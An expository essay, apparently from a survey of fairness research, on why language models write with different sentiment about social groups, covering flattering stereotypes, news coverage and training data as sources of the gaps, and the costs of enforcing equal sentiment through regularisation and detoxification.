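High sentiment can itself be part of the harm. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people of different races and genders. The descriptions were very positive on average, scoring 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers then looked for words that set a group apart. For Black women, a word counted if it appeared significantly more often in their descriptions than in those of white people, and also more often than in those of men. This picked out "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women. None of the distinctive words for any group had negative sentiment. Cheng and colleagues connect "resilience" to the stereotype of the strong Black woman, which other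 researchers have linked to psychological distress, and argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that efforts to reduce bias caused some of this. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Each word contradicts an old stereotype, but mentioning independence only for women suggests that it is surprising in a woman. The researchers could not test this explanation because OpenAI had not published its methods.

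More recent work supports this. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to write social media posts as people with disabilities, then compared the results with posts by disabled Reddit users. The models' posts were often much more upbeat and left out many of the difficulties that the real posts described. People who discuss a disability on Reddit may be having a harder time than most disabled people, so part of the difference in mood could come from the choice of comparison. The models also linked careers and entertainment more often with people who had no stated disability. The choice of Reddit users would not explain that difference, because the researchers found it by comparing the models' own posts with one another.

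Protecting groups from insults does little to prevent flattering stereotypes. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at an AI security company, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on sentences with a blank to fill in with the name of a group. For race, the models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative, such as "criminal", but only 3.4% when it was positive, such as "refined". For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the group that the stereotype predicts. A forced choice between groups exaggerates stereotyping because it leaves no room for an ordinary answer, but this applies to both positive and negative descriptions, so it cannot easily explain the difference in refusals.

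Measuring regard instead of sentiment does not solve this. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that one version of its method raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's texts with positive regard from 46% to 74%, and counts the rise as an improvement. Some of it may be, but a sentence praising a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity" would probably also count as positive regard. Corvi and colleagues give that sentence as an example of demeaning a group, because it reduces people to one flattering trait.

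### Intensity and evasive answers

Texts with similar sentiment can also differ in how strongly they express it. In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) prompted 19 models for opinions on 500 people, places, events, organisations and groups from twelve post-Soviet countries. They used two other language models to rate each answer from 0 to 1 for valence (how positive it was), arousal (how emotionally intense it was) and dominance (how powerful the subject seemed). Despite the study's title, these ratings do not measure regard in Sheng's sense.

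The main judge gave all 19 models similar average valence scores, between 0.61 and 0.76. Average intensity varied more, from 0.34 for YandexGPT to 0.58 for GLM-4.7. When asked about the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, YandexGPT wrote about the importance of earthquake safety, while Gemma dwelt on the scale of the suffering. Both answers were negative, but YandexGPT's scored 0.60 for intensity and Gemma's scored 0.95.

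More evasive models tended to score lower on intensity, with a correlation of −0.81 between intensity and the share of generic answers. The judge flagged 55% of YandexGPT's answers as generic, compared with about 1% of GLM-4.7's. Generic answers alone did not explain the difference in intensity. When Chetvergov and colleagues excluded them, the most evasive cluster of models still scored 0.14 lower than the most expressive one.

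However, the intensity measurements are shaky. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.89 for valence but only 0.46 for intensity, although the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. All the prompts were in Russian, so a model with weak Russian might sound calmer for that reason, and most of the models were small open ones. The differences also shrank when the prompt asked for a description instead of an opinion. Most importantly, the range of 0.61 to 0.76 describes averages for whole models over all 500 subjects, only 78 of which were social groups, so it does not show that any model treated those groups equally. The study does support the narrower point that a model could meet a sentiment target with bland answers and a sentiment score would not reveal it.

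### Judging a text by its use

Whether a bland answer is a fault depends on its purpose. Restraint suits an encyclopedia entry on an earthquake better than a speech at a memorial. Whether a difference in tone between groups does harm also depends on purpose. A slightly less warm short story about a Moroccan character may do no harm, but a curt explanation of why a Moroccan applicant did not get a job could discourage them from appealing.

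In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, explain a given decision about a job, a loan, medical priority or legal risk. The two prompts in each of the 400 pairs described the same case and decision and differed only in the person's demographic details. The sentiment of the two explanations differed by an average of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the median difference was only 0.08, so a minority of pairs with very large differences pulled up the average.

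Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, but the test is weak because it used the absolute difference within each pair, which is above zero whenever the two explanations differ at all. Controls like those in *Poli-Bias* would have shown how much difference to expect regardless of demographic group. The study's setting is better chosen than its statistics, because it makes clear who might be harmed and how.

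Testing a model in a particular use can also catch problems that friendly wording hides. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models answered factual questions after reading a short biography of the user. The answers were less accurate and more often condescending for users whose education, English proficiency or country of origin made them more vulnerable. The researchers found the condescension by reading the answers. A sentiment classifier might have missed it, since people often patronise others in a warm tone.

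### A floor instead of equality

A developer who gives up on equality still needs some standard, and one option is a floor of respect below which no group may fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues' idea of a minimum for every group could apply to sentiment, but then honest accounts of massacres would count against a model. A floor of respect would instead limit how often a model demeans people. If $q_a$ is the share of texts about group *a* that demean it, the rule is

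$$q_a \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } a$$

where ε is a small number. With ε set at 10 texts in 10,000, two models might compare as follows:

| | Demeaning texts about A, per 10,000 | Demeaning texts about B, per 10,000 | Equal rates? | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Model 2 | 2 | 9 | No | Yes |

Most people would prefer Model 2. A floor also avoids levelling down, because making the texts about A worse never helps B reach the floor.

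The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the general idea in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same, a view called sufficientarianism. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and only forty are available. Equal shares give everyone four units, and all ten die, while unequal shares can save eight.

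Frankfurt's example depends on scarcity, but a model can write respectfully about every group at once. Another of his arguments applies better to language models. He thought that people who keep comparing their share with others' overlook what they themselves need. An audit that only compares texts about bakers with texts about accountants could likewise miss whether either set is any good.

Critics usually accept that having enough is important but deny that it is all that matters, a distinction Paula Casal drew in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007). In the table, Model 2 demeans B four and a half times as often as A, and the floor gives its developer no reason to fix this. Like a minimum for sentiment, the floor also lets a model always be polite about one nationality and always be enthusiastic about another. A supporter of harm prevention could answer that relentless enthusiasm is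 probably a stereotype too, but this answer will not cover every case.

Another objection is that any threshold looks arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 10 demeaning texts in 10,000 and 11. A threshold can also distort priorities if a developer tries to get as many groups as possible to meet it. Bringing three groups from 11 down to 10 would then count for more than bringing one group from 80 down to 20, although the second change prevents far more harm. So a floor works better as a minimum requirement than as a complete account of what a model should aim for.

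Checking a floor is also hard. If 10 texts in 10,000 are demeaning and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 100 harmless texts and at most 10 harmful ones. People would have to read the flagged texts. They would also have to read some of the unflagged ones, because models recognise hatred of some groups better than hatred of others.

### Patterns that no single text reveals

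Supporters of distributional targets can reply that some harms appear only when one compares many texts. Suppose a model calls 30% of its fictional Black women resilient and 3% of its white men. Each description may be unobjectionable, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time would approve them all and miss the stereotype, which lies in the difference between the two rates. Cheng and colleagues could find such patterns only by comparing word frequencies across many descriptions.

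Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers particular acts, not distributions, though they believe others could adapt it. Chetvergov and colleagues similarly argue that a model could make a large body of text less intense about certain subjects without any one answer looking unusual. Preventing harms case by case would miss such a shift.

Someone who wants to prevent harms can still check aggregates without making equality the target. A large Wasserstein-1 distance, or a word that is ten times as common for one group as for another, would prompt people to read a sample of the texts and decide whether anything is wrong. Such a check should use several wordings of each prompt, since DeepMind's report on its language model Gopher found that the wording of a template changes the results. It should also cover jobs, topics and recurring words, because a check on sentiment alone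 would have flagged few of the flattering descriptions in *Marked Personas*.

But if the readers conclude that the model calls Black women resilient too often, someone has to decide how often would be right. The target could be how often the model calls white men resilient, or how often Black women describe themselves that way. These are the equal-distribution and record-matching targets, applied to a word instead of a sentiment score. Avoiding a sentiment target is therefore easier than avoiding distributional targets altogether.

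## How history, news coverage and training produce the gaps

Anyone deciding how often a model should call Black women resilient, or how gloomily it should write about Syria, will want to know why it writes about them as it does now. People who defend a sentiment gap tend to trace it to events, such as a war, while critics tend to trace it to prejudice in the training text or to the developer's choices. These causes act in sequence. Something happens, people write about part of it, and a developer collects part of what they wrote. A model learns to predict that text (pretraining), the developer trains it further to act as an assistant (post-training), and a user types a prompt. Each step can widen or narrow the gap.

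### From events to articles

Newspaper coverage of Muslims is the best-studied case of the first step. In *Media portrayals of Muslims*, Bleich and van der Veen (2018) measured the tone of 853,839 articles that mentioned Muslims, Hindus, Jews or Catholics in 17 American newspapers between 1996 and 2015. They scored each article with eight lists of positive and negative words, divided the scores by the article's length and averaged the results. On their scale, zero is the average tone of 48,135 articles on all kinds of topics, and one unit is the standard deviation of tone across those articles.

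| Articles that mention | Average tone | Use a word such as "terrorist" or "extremist" | Name only foreign places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | −0.83 | 48% | 11% |
| Hindus | −0.06 | 24% | 15% |
| Jews | 0.05 | 17% | 5% |
| Catholics | 0.18 | under 6% | 2% |

The average article that mentioned Muslims was more negative than 81% of newspaper articles in general. To see how much of this came from subject matter, Bleich and van der Veen used a regression to control for extremism, foreign settings, the type and politics of the newspaper, and whether the article appeared after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The gap between articles about Muslims and those about the other three groups fell from 0.951 to 0.654, so 69% of it remained. An article about Muslims that didn't mention extremism was about as negative as an article about one of the other groups that did.

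Some of the remaining 69% of the gap probably comes from wars and violence that the coarse controls missed, so the figure is not a measure of prejudice. An article counted as being about extremism only if it contained one of five word stems, which a report on a civil war could easily lack. It counted as foreign only if it named no American place, and many reports on the Iraq war must have mentioned Washington.

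The controls could also attribute too much of the gap to subject matter. Journalists choose words like "fanatic", and editors decide how many stories about extremism to print. Separating subject from tone, as in the example of countries A and B above, treats both choices as part of the subject.

Coverage can also be negative without being hostile. One sentence that scored around −1 reported that Bosnian Muslims were demanding to return to a town held by Serbs.

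A newspaper can change the average tone of its coverage just by changing its mix of stories. Bleich, Souffrant and colleagues (2018), in *Most news coverage of Muslims is negative*, found that the negativity disappears in articles about religious devotion. They suggest that more such stories might soften readers' prejudices.

The attacks of 2001 changed the amount of coverage and its subject more than its tone. Bleich and van der Veen listed the 25 days with the most articles about any one of the four religions. The religion was Islam on 22 of those days, all in the weeks after the attacks. Their paper *What Did 9/11 Mean for U.S. Media Coverage of Muslims and Islam?* describes a lasting rise in the number of articles about Muslims and a sharp rise in the share that linked them to terrorism or extremism. But their book *Covering Muslims* (2021) found that coverage did not become more negative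 in the long run, and that it was just as negative in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The change of subject still matters because a language model trained on these articles will mention terrorism about as often as they did.

Portrayals can also change quickly when politics changes. Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025) studied the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, from 1950 to 2019 in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*. Word embeddings represent words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. Ma and colleagues built separate embeddings for each decade, found the traits that lay closer to one group than to its counterpart (women and men, for example), and averaged how positive those traits are.

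For women, the average was 1.70 in the 1960s, −0.57 in the 1970s and 1.05 in the 1980s. For poor people, it fell from 1.17 to −0.80 in the 1980s, after the market reforms of 1978. Other portrayals hardly changed. Ethnic minorities scored between 1.31 and 1.88 in every decade, and "simple" and "unsophisticated" were always among the traits typically associated with them. In embeddings the researchers built for single years, a group's associations usually correlated above 0.8 with those of the year before, but correlations fell below 0.4 during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976.

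So events can change how a group is portrayed even when the group itself has not changed. In the 1980s, China's Communist Party changed its economic policy, and its newspaper began to write about poor people differently, though they had not become less admirable. The study describes the official view, not what ordinary people thought, and it rates old texts by how positive the words seem today. Even so, it raises a problem for the record-matching target, since a developer who wanted to match this newspaper would have to choose a decade.

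### From articles to training data

Developers train on a selection of what people have written, and they give some sources more weight than others. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. News articles made up 29% of the tokens in its text collection but only 10% of those used in training. Wikipedia's share rose from 0.2% to 2%. The researchers chose these proportions to get the best performance on other tasks, so any effect on how Gopher portrays Syrians was unintended.

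Such choices can matter a great deal. Suppose one week in ten is violent in some country, and newspapers print 50 articles about the country in a violent week and 10 in a quiet one. Suppose also that the web holds as much other text about the country, such as recipes and travel guides, as it does news, and that a developer samples news at a quarter of the rate of other text, roughly as DeepMind did:

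| Step | Share that comes from violent weeks |
|---|---|
| Weeks | 10% |
| News articles | 36% |
| All text about the country | 18% |
| Text the model sees in training | 7% |

In this example, the newspapers more than tripled the share of violence, and the developer then cut it to less than a resident would experience. Nobody wrote anything false or showed any dislike of the country.

Training data also affects how toxic a model's text is. Rae and colleagues compared three models of nearly the same size, generating 25 texts at a time without a prompt. A model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, produced at least one toxic text in 12% of these batches. The figure was 19% for a model trained on DeepMind's own collection and 42% for GPT-2. Rae and colleagues concluded that how a dataset is built probably affects toxicity more than model size does.

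Filters can affect groups differently. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten large text collections for words on a list of potentially offensive terms. The makers of one collection, C4, had removed pages containing certain words. Only 47 uses of offensive terms unrelated to minorities remained, but C4 still had 158,000 uses of potentially offensive terms for minorities because the filter and the list covered different words.

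Two studies have measured sentiment towards groups in training text, and their results appear to disagree. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) examined the collection of that name, which combines 22 sources. They found that sentiment around phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" was negative on average for every racial group. Elazar and colleagues found neutral or weakly positive sentiment around most terms for race, religion and gender. Their collections included the Pile, so different texts cannot fully explain the difference.

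Elazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method. They scored whole sentences, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged the sentiment of the words that most often appeared in the same sentences as the phrase. The second method could easily give a lower figure. If crime reports keep repeating "suspect" and "killed" while kind descriptions of people use many different words, the list of frequent words will include the negative words but few of the kind ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that context also contributed, since news reports often use phrases like "asian man" to describe suspects. An article about an Asian man's bakery would probably not mention his race.

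Both studies nevertheless found the lowest sentiment around "black". Gao and colleagues put it at −0.15, and Elazar and colleagues found the same pattern in every collection they tested for sentiment. Because two methods agree, this finding about the text is fairly secure, but its cause is less clear. In the Pile, the four words most strongly associated with "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". "Unarmed" and "civil" probably come largely from writing about police shootings and civil rights, much of it sympathetic, while "criminal" and "scary" look more like stereotypes. An average sentiment score doesn't distinguish writing about injustice suffered by Black people from writing that is prejudiced against them.

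The gaps between religious groups depended on the source. In the Pile, the lowest sentiment was around "Jew", which Gao and colleagues think may reflect the word's use as an insult. In the American newspapers, articles that mentioned Jews were slightly more positive than average. A model's sentiment towards a religious group could therefore change with the share of newspapers in its training data.

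### What pretraining passes on

Rae and colleagues also tested what Gopher had learned about groups. For nationality, they combined thirty sentence openings with the ten countries from Huang and colleagues' 2019 study. Gopher generated 100 continuations of 50 tokens for each combination, or 3,000 texts per country. Google's sentiment service scored only the continuations, to limit any effect of the country's name in the prompt on the score.

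The countries fell into two clusters, with all the Middle Eastern ones in the lower cluster. The researchers ran the same test on five smaller models, down to 44 million parameters, and found no clear trend with size. If the gaps were mistakes that came from learning the training text poorly, larger models should have made fewer of them, so this result fits the view that the gaps were already in the data. The models may still have widened or narrowed the gaps, as the small models in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* seem to have done with some of those in Wikipedia's text.

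To explain the scores, Rae and colleagues counted which words Gopher used more often for one group than for another. Texts about Syria contained "flee" and "escape" more often than texts about Iceland, which more often contained "see" and "eat". "Flee" and "escape" also set Syria apart from Iran, whose typical verbs included "visit" and "travel". So Gopher had learned something specific about Syria, presumably from text about the civil war, rather than just repeating one grim picture of the Middle East. But this doesn't explain why Iran was also in the lower cluster, since "visit" and "travel" are not gloomy words.

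Some groups scored low because of the topics they were mentioned with, not because of dislike. Texts about "White" people had some of the most negative sentiment of any racial group, and their typical nouns included "racist" and "racism". When the prompt mentioned no race, average sentiment was slightly positive. Rae and colleagues explain that English text often leaves the majority's race unstated. Writers mostly call someone white when race is the topic, and then the topic is often racism. Among occupations, sheriffs scored low, and typical adjectives in texts about them included "dangerous", while those for bakers included "delicious" and "sweet".

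The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In a separate test, larger models linked jobs with men or women slightly less strongly when the prompt used "was", but not when it used "is". The researchers therefore preferred to measure sentiment with many prompts and fewer texts per prompt, which also gave somewhat less noisy results in early trials.

They warned that enforcing equal sentiment across countries "might erase historical and political context", and gave the words about Syria as their example. How far the warning applies depends on the sentence. One of their thirty openings was "The history of Syria is characterized by", and a cheerful continuation would leave out something important. But others were "The landscape of Syria is" and "A musician from Syria is coming next week, and". A model that brings up refugees in these cases adds context that nobody asked for. Syria's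 low score is an average over both kinds of opening, so it doesn't show how much of the low sentiment comes from sentences where the warning applies.

### What post-training changes

Gopher had only been pretrained, but the assistants people use have also been post-trained. In post-training, developers train a model on examples of good answers and then reward answers that people or other models rate highly. Many researchers have assumed that bias comes mainly from the pretraining text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested this by comparing seven small open models before and after post-training.

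Their test measures preference between countries, not sentiment. In one of its 79 scenarios, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model must say which country acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent put 28 pairs of countries into the scenarios in both orders, and kept the 31 scenarios in which most models gave consistent answers to the two questions. The score for China is

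$$\log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{the other country})$$

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. Zero is neutral, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour. For the four models from Chinese companies, with English prompts, the scores were:

| Model | Company | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | 2.91 |
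| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction their developer's country would suggest, though with so few models this could be chance (*p* = 0.125). Only Qwen among the Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China. Differences between countries grew during post-training in every model except GLM, where the spread shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 3.8.

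A test with invented countries makes it harder to attribute Qwen's preference to real events. Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral preferred Bretherland. Neither country has a history, so the models must have been responding to the names, perhaps because they resemble those of real places. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37 but did not remove the preference.

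This is good evidence that post-training can create a preference, or at least bring one out, but weaker evidence that pretraining plays no part. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned to answer questions, so a neutral score may mean that the test missed a preference. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Qwen scored only 0.84 when it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. A model might also side with China in a border dispute yet write equally warmly about people from both countries.

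Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training caused the result, or whether any company intended it. A preference for one country could be a side effect of training a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests. Cheng and colleagues suspected a similar side effect when they found flattering stereotypes in GPT-3.5's descriptions.

### The language of the prompt and the user's nationality

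The last possible source of gaps is the language of the prompt. In Bladon and Bent's test, the French model Mistral scored −1.46 for France when the prompt was in English and 0.45 when it was in French. But Mistral gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French, so the comparison is unreliable. With Chinese prompts, five of the seven models became more favourable to China, though this could be chance. All four Chinese models became less favourable to China with French prompts.

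Such shifts may arise partly because each language has its own written record. French and Chinese newspapers cover different events and describe the same events differently, so a model prompted in French may draw more on what French speakers have written. For Mistral, the language of the story mattered much more than the language of the question about it, which fits this explanation. Translation might also contribute to the shifts, because a language model translated the scenarios.

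A user's nationality can also affect a model's sentiment. *BIPOLAR* (2025) measured models' sentiment towards the two sides of a conflict. In Llama and Mistral models, stating a citizenship in the prompt shifted sentiment much more than stating a language did, and the shift favoured the citizen's own side. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini shifted much less on average.

The newer models in *Poli-Bias* did not reliably favour the user's country either. Abboud and colleagues found a statistically significant shift only in Qwen3.5-397B, where 21% of answers moved towards the user's country and 9% away from it. Two Qwen models also became softer towards an aggressor when the user came from that country. Yet even when stating a nationality favoured neither side, it changed the answers by an average of 2.06 to 4.22 points on the 15-point scale for unevenness. A developer who checked only whether answers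 favoured the user's country would miss most of these changes.

### From "historical" to "acceptable"

The warning about erasing history is convincing for an account of the war in Syria, where text is gloomy because of what happened and removing the gloom would falsify history. It doesn't justify sentiment gaps in general, because every gap has a history. An editor's decision to print another story about terrorism instead of one about Ramadan is a historical event, and so is a political campaign in the People's Daily. If a historical origin made a gap acceptable, gaps that come from prejudice would be acceptable too.

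The argument conflates the events a text describes with the events that led someone to write it. The Syrian war can justify a grim sentence about it, because the reader learns something true. Selective coverage explains why a model mentions the war in a sentence about a visiting musician, but does not justify the mention.

All writing is selective, and newspapers aren't at fault for reporting wars because wars matter more than concerts. But newsworthiness is a standard for deciding what to print in a newspaper. It doesn't justify the same gaps in a language model's writing, because someone who asks an assistant for a story about a Muslim family isn't asking what was newsworthy about Muslims.

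News coverage can also shape attitudes towards a group. In an online experiment reported in *Assessing the Effect of Media Tone on Attitudes toward Muslims* (Bleich, Carpenter and van der Veen, 2021), people read articles about Muslims or Catholics that differed in tone. The tone affected their reported attitudes towards the group, partly by changing how anxious they felt. One experiment is very different from years of reading newspapers, but if coverage has even some of this effect outside the experiment, opinion surveys partly measure what people have read. A model that matched the surveys would then indirectly reproduce newspapers' choices about what to report, and might influence how its own readers answer later surveys.

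### Which causes each position would correct

The four positions treat these causes differently:

| Cause of the gap | Equal distributions | Matching the record | Equality in equal contexts | Preventing harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events such as wars | Correct | Keep | Keep where the text is about the event | Keep, unless the text demeans or erases people |
| Selective coverage or data collection | Correct | Keep if the reference is the training text | Correct the tone, and the choice of subject only if context must come from the user | Correct if it leads to stereotypes |
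| Post-training | Correct | Correct | Correct within each context | Correct if harmful |
| Language of the prompt | Correct within each language | Depends on whether each language has its own record | Depends on whether language counts as context | Correct if harmful |

The positions come closest to agreement on gaps that post-training produces. Hardly anyone would defend a preference for Zhaodong over Bretherland, since no event or record supports it. But a developer who takes the training text as the reference would also have to undo post-training that made a model more positive about a group than that text is. Few supporters of record-matching would welcome this, which gives them a reason to choose a different reference.

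The sharpest disagreement is over selective coverage. Supporters of equal distributions don't need to know what caused a gap, but their approach would also remove the effects of real wars. Everyone else has to separate causes that are mixed together in the same text. The effect of post-training is fairly easy to isolate, because a developer can run the same prompts on its model before and after. Separating the effects of a war from those of newspapers' preference for stories about it is much harder. Bleich and van der Veen could do so only roughly, even with more than 850,000 articles.

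## What enforcing equal sentiment does to the text

Under the equal-distribution target, a war could not lower the sentiment of text about a country. The DeepMind researchers who tested Gopher on Syria warned that this might erase history. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, because researchers have trained models to have smaller sentiment gaps and checked what else changed. The text might become less relevant to its subject, so that a sentence about a baker could be about anyone, or it might become false, for example by describing a massacre as cheerful.

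### Two training penalties

Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted a small Wasserstein-1 distance between groups, but measuring it during training would have meant generating many texts for every prompt. They instead used the model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the words so far. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's list, so prompts that produce similar lists will be followed by similar text.

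They began by training two models in the ordinary way, one on news articles and one on Wikipedia. Next they trained a small classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the model's hidden states, using labels from Google's sentiment service. Then they trained the models further on text that contained a word from their lists of countries, occupations and names. At each such word, for example "accountant", the software swapped in another from the same list, such as "baker", and compared the model's hidden states for the two versions. The training loss for a text *x* with swapped version *x̃* was

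$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{LM}(x) + \lambda \cdot d(x, \tilde{x})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, *d* is a penalty for the difference between the two versions, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

In embedding regularisation, *d* compares the hidden states directly. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two texts' hidden states, averaged over the last two layers, so it is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. This penalises every difference between bakers and accountants, including those unrelated to sentiment, such as bakers working with flour and accountants with tax returns.

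Sentiment regularisation first passes the hidden states through the sentiment classifier, and *d* compares only the outputs. The model can then still write about different subjects, such as flour and tax returns, as long as the text is equally positive about both. This works only if the classifier can separate sentiment from everything else, which is difficult when text about some subjects is nearly always negative.

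### Smaller gaps and less relevant text

Both methods reduced the gaps, and stronger penalties usually reduced them further. Huang and colleagues also had people rate text from the original model and from one with sentiment regularisation. The distance between the rating distributions for "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you" fell from 0.333 to 0.056. With only 50 texts per prompt, two samples from the same distribution could easily be that far apart, so this gap may have vanished. The distance between "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell by about half, from 0.291 to 0.155.

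The text also became less relevant. To measure this, the researchers used a separate model to compare each continuation with its prompt, and counted the continuation as relevant if the similarity was above 0.4. They also counted how often a continuation mentioned the group word. For occupations, the news model's results were:

| Penalty | Relevant to the prompt | Mention the occupation | Perplexity | Perplexity on articles naming a listed occupation |
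|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.5 |

The relevance measure is strict. It gave a score of 0.301 to a continuation of "My friend is a baker, and we" about getting together to bake cookies, which counted as irrelevant. A good continuation also doesn't have to mention baking, since friends do other things together, such as going to the cinema. The fall from 17.9% therefore matters more than the low level. Human judgements of relevance agreed fairly well with the measure (a rank correlation of 0.72).

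Losses were smaller in some other tests. With the weaker sentiment penalty (λ = 10), the news model's relevance for countries fell only from 33.9% to 33.7%, and its relevance for personal names did not fall. The Wikipedia model lost much more with the strongest embedding penalty, which cut the share of its texts that repeated the person's name from 53.5% to 0.2%. At comparable levels of relevance, sentiment regularisation produced smaller gaps than embedding regularisation, so part of the loss came from the choice of method.

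These results are dated, since the models had at most 708 million parameters and often produced nonsense even without a penalty. The experiment shows that these two methods made sentiment more equal but the text less relevant in weak models. It can't show how much relevance a current model would lose.

### Why perplexity hides the loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. It barely changed in this experiment, even on articles that contained one of the listed occupations, because the group word helps to predict very few of an article's tokens. If the group word matters for one token in 200, and the penalised model gives that token a tenth of its former probability, the average loss rises by ln(10)/200, or about 0.012, and perplexity goes from 18.0 to 18.2.

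Articles also contain other clues. A report about an accountant probably mentions audits or tax, so a model that has learned to ignore the word "accountant" can still predict the rest of the report. In "My friend is an accountant, and we", "accountant" is the only clue.

A model that ignored the group word would have a sentiment gap of zero. It would be just as likely to produce any given text after "baker" as after "accountant", so any classifier would find the same distribution of scores for both. Huang and colleagues came close to this with an embedding penalty of λ = 1,000. When they fixed the random seed, the model wrote almost the same continuation for a sentence about a new job as a sheriff and the same sentence about a designer, and the text suited neither job. Only 1.1% of the model's texts mentioned the occupation.

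Researchers still try to reduce bias by making a model's whole predictions more alike across groups. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same next-word probabilities for prompts that differ only in the demographic term. When tested on pairs of sentences, Llama 2 then preferred the stereotyped one 54.1% of the time for gender, down from 60.3%, and 55.6% for race, down from 67.6%. The ideal is 50%. They report that the models understood language about as well as before, but this, like perplexity, is weak evidence that text about a group still fits the group.

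Training a model to overlook a group may not remove the bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) traces some hidden racial associations in aligned models to a failure to recognise that "black" and "white" refer to race. When the researchers inserted the model's own internal activations for these words, taken from a prompt clearly about race, the model linked "black" with weapons 57.5% of the time, down from 90%, and with negative words 75% of the time, down from 100%. The experiment measured word associations rather than the tone of generated text, but it suggests that awareness of a group can sometimes reduce bias.

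### Detoxification and text about minorities

Training models to be less toxic, which is related to enforcing equal sentiment, can have side effects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. Given the first half of a tweet in African-American English, all the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

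Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train the methods. Annotators often mistake African-American English for rudeness, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found much the same in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, with a model that DeepMind trained on filtered web pages. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. The filtered model became worse at predicting text about every group, but the decline was greater for actresses than for actors. Among ethnic groups, it was greatest for Hispanic Americans, whom the unfiltered model had handled best. Of the filtered model's texts that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified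 models to be harmless.

Loss revealed the damage in these cases because the researchers measured it on text by or about the affected groups, but even then it can miss a great deal. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a share ε of texts, it cannot raise the average loss per token on a document of *n* tokens by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

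With ε at 1% and a document of 500 tokens, the limit is 0.009, even if the filter rejects nearly every text about actresses.

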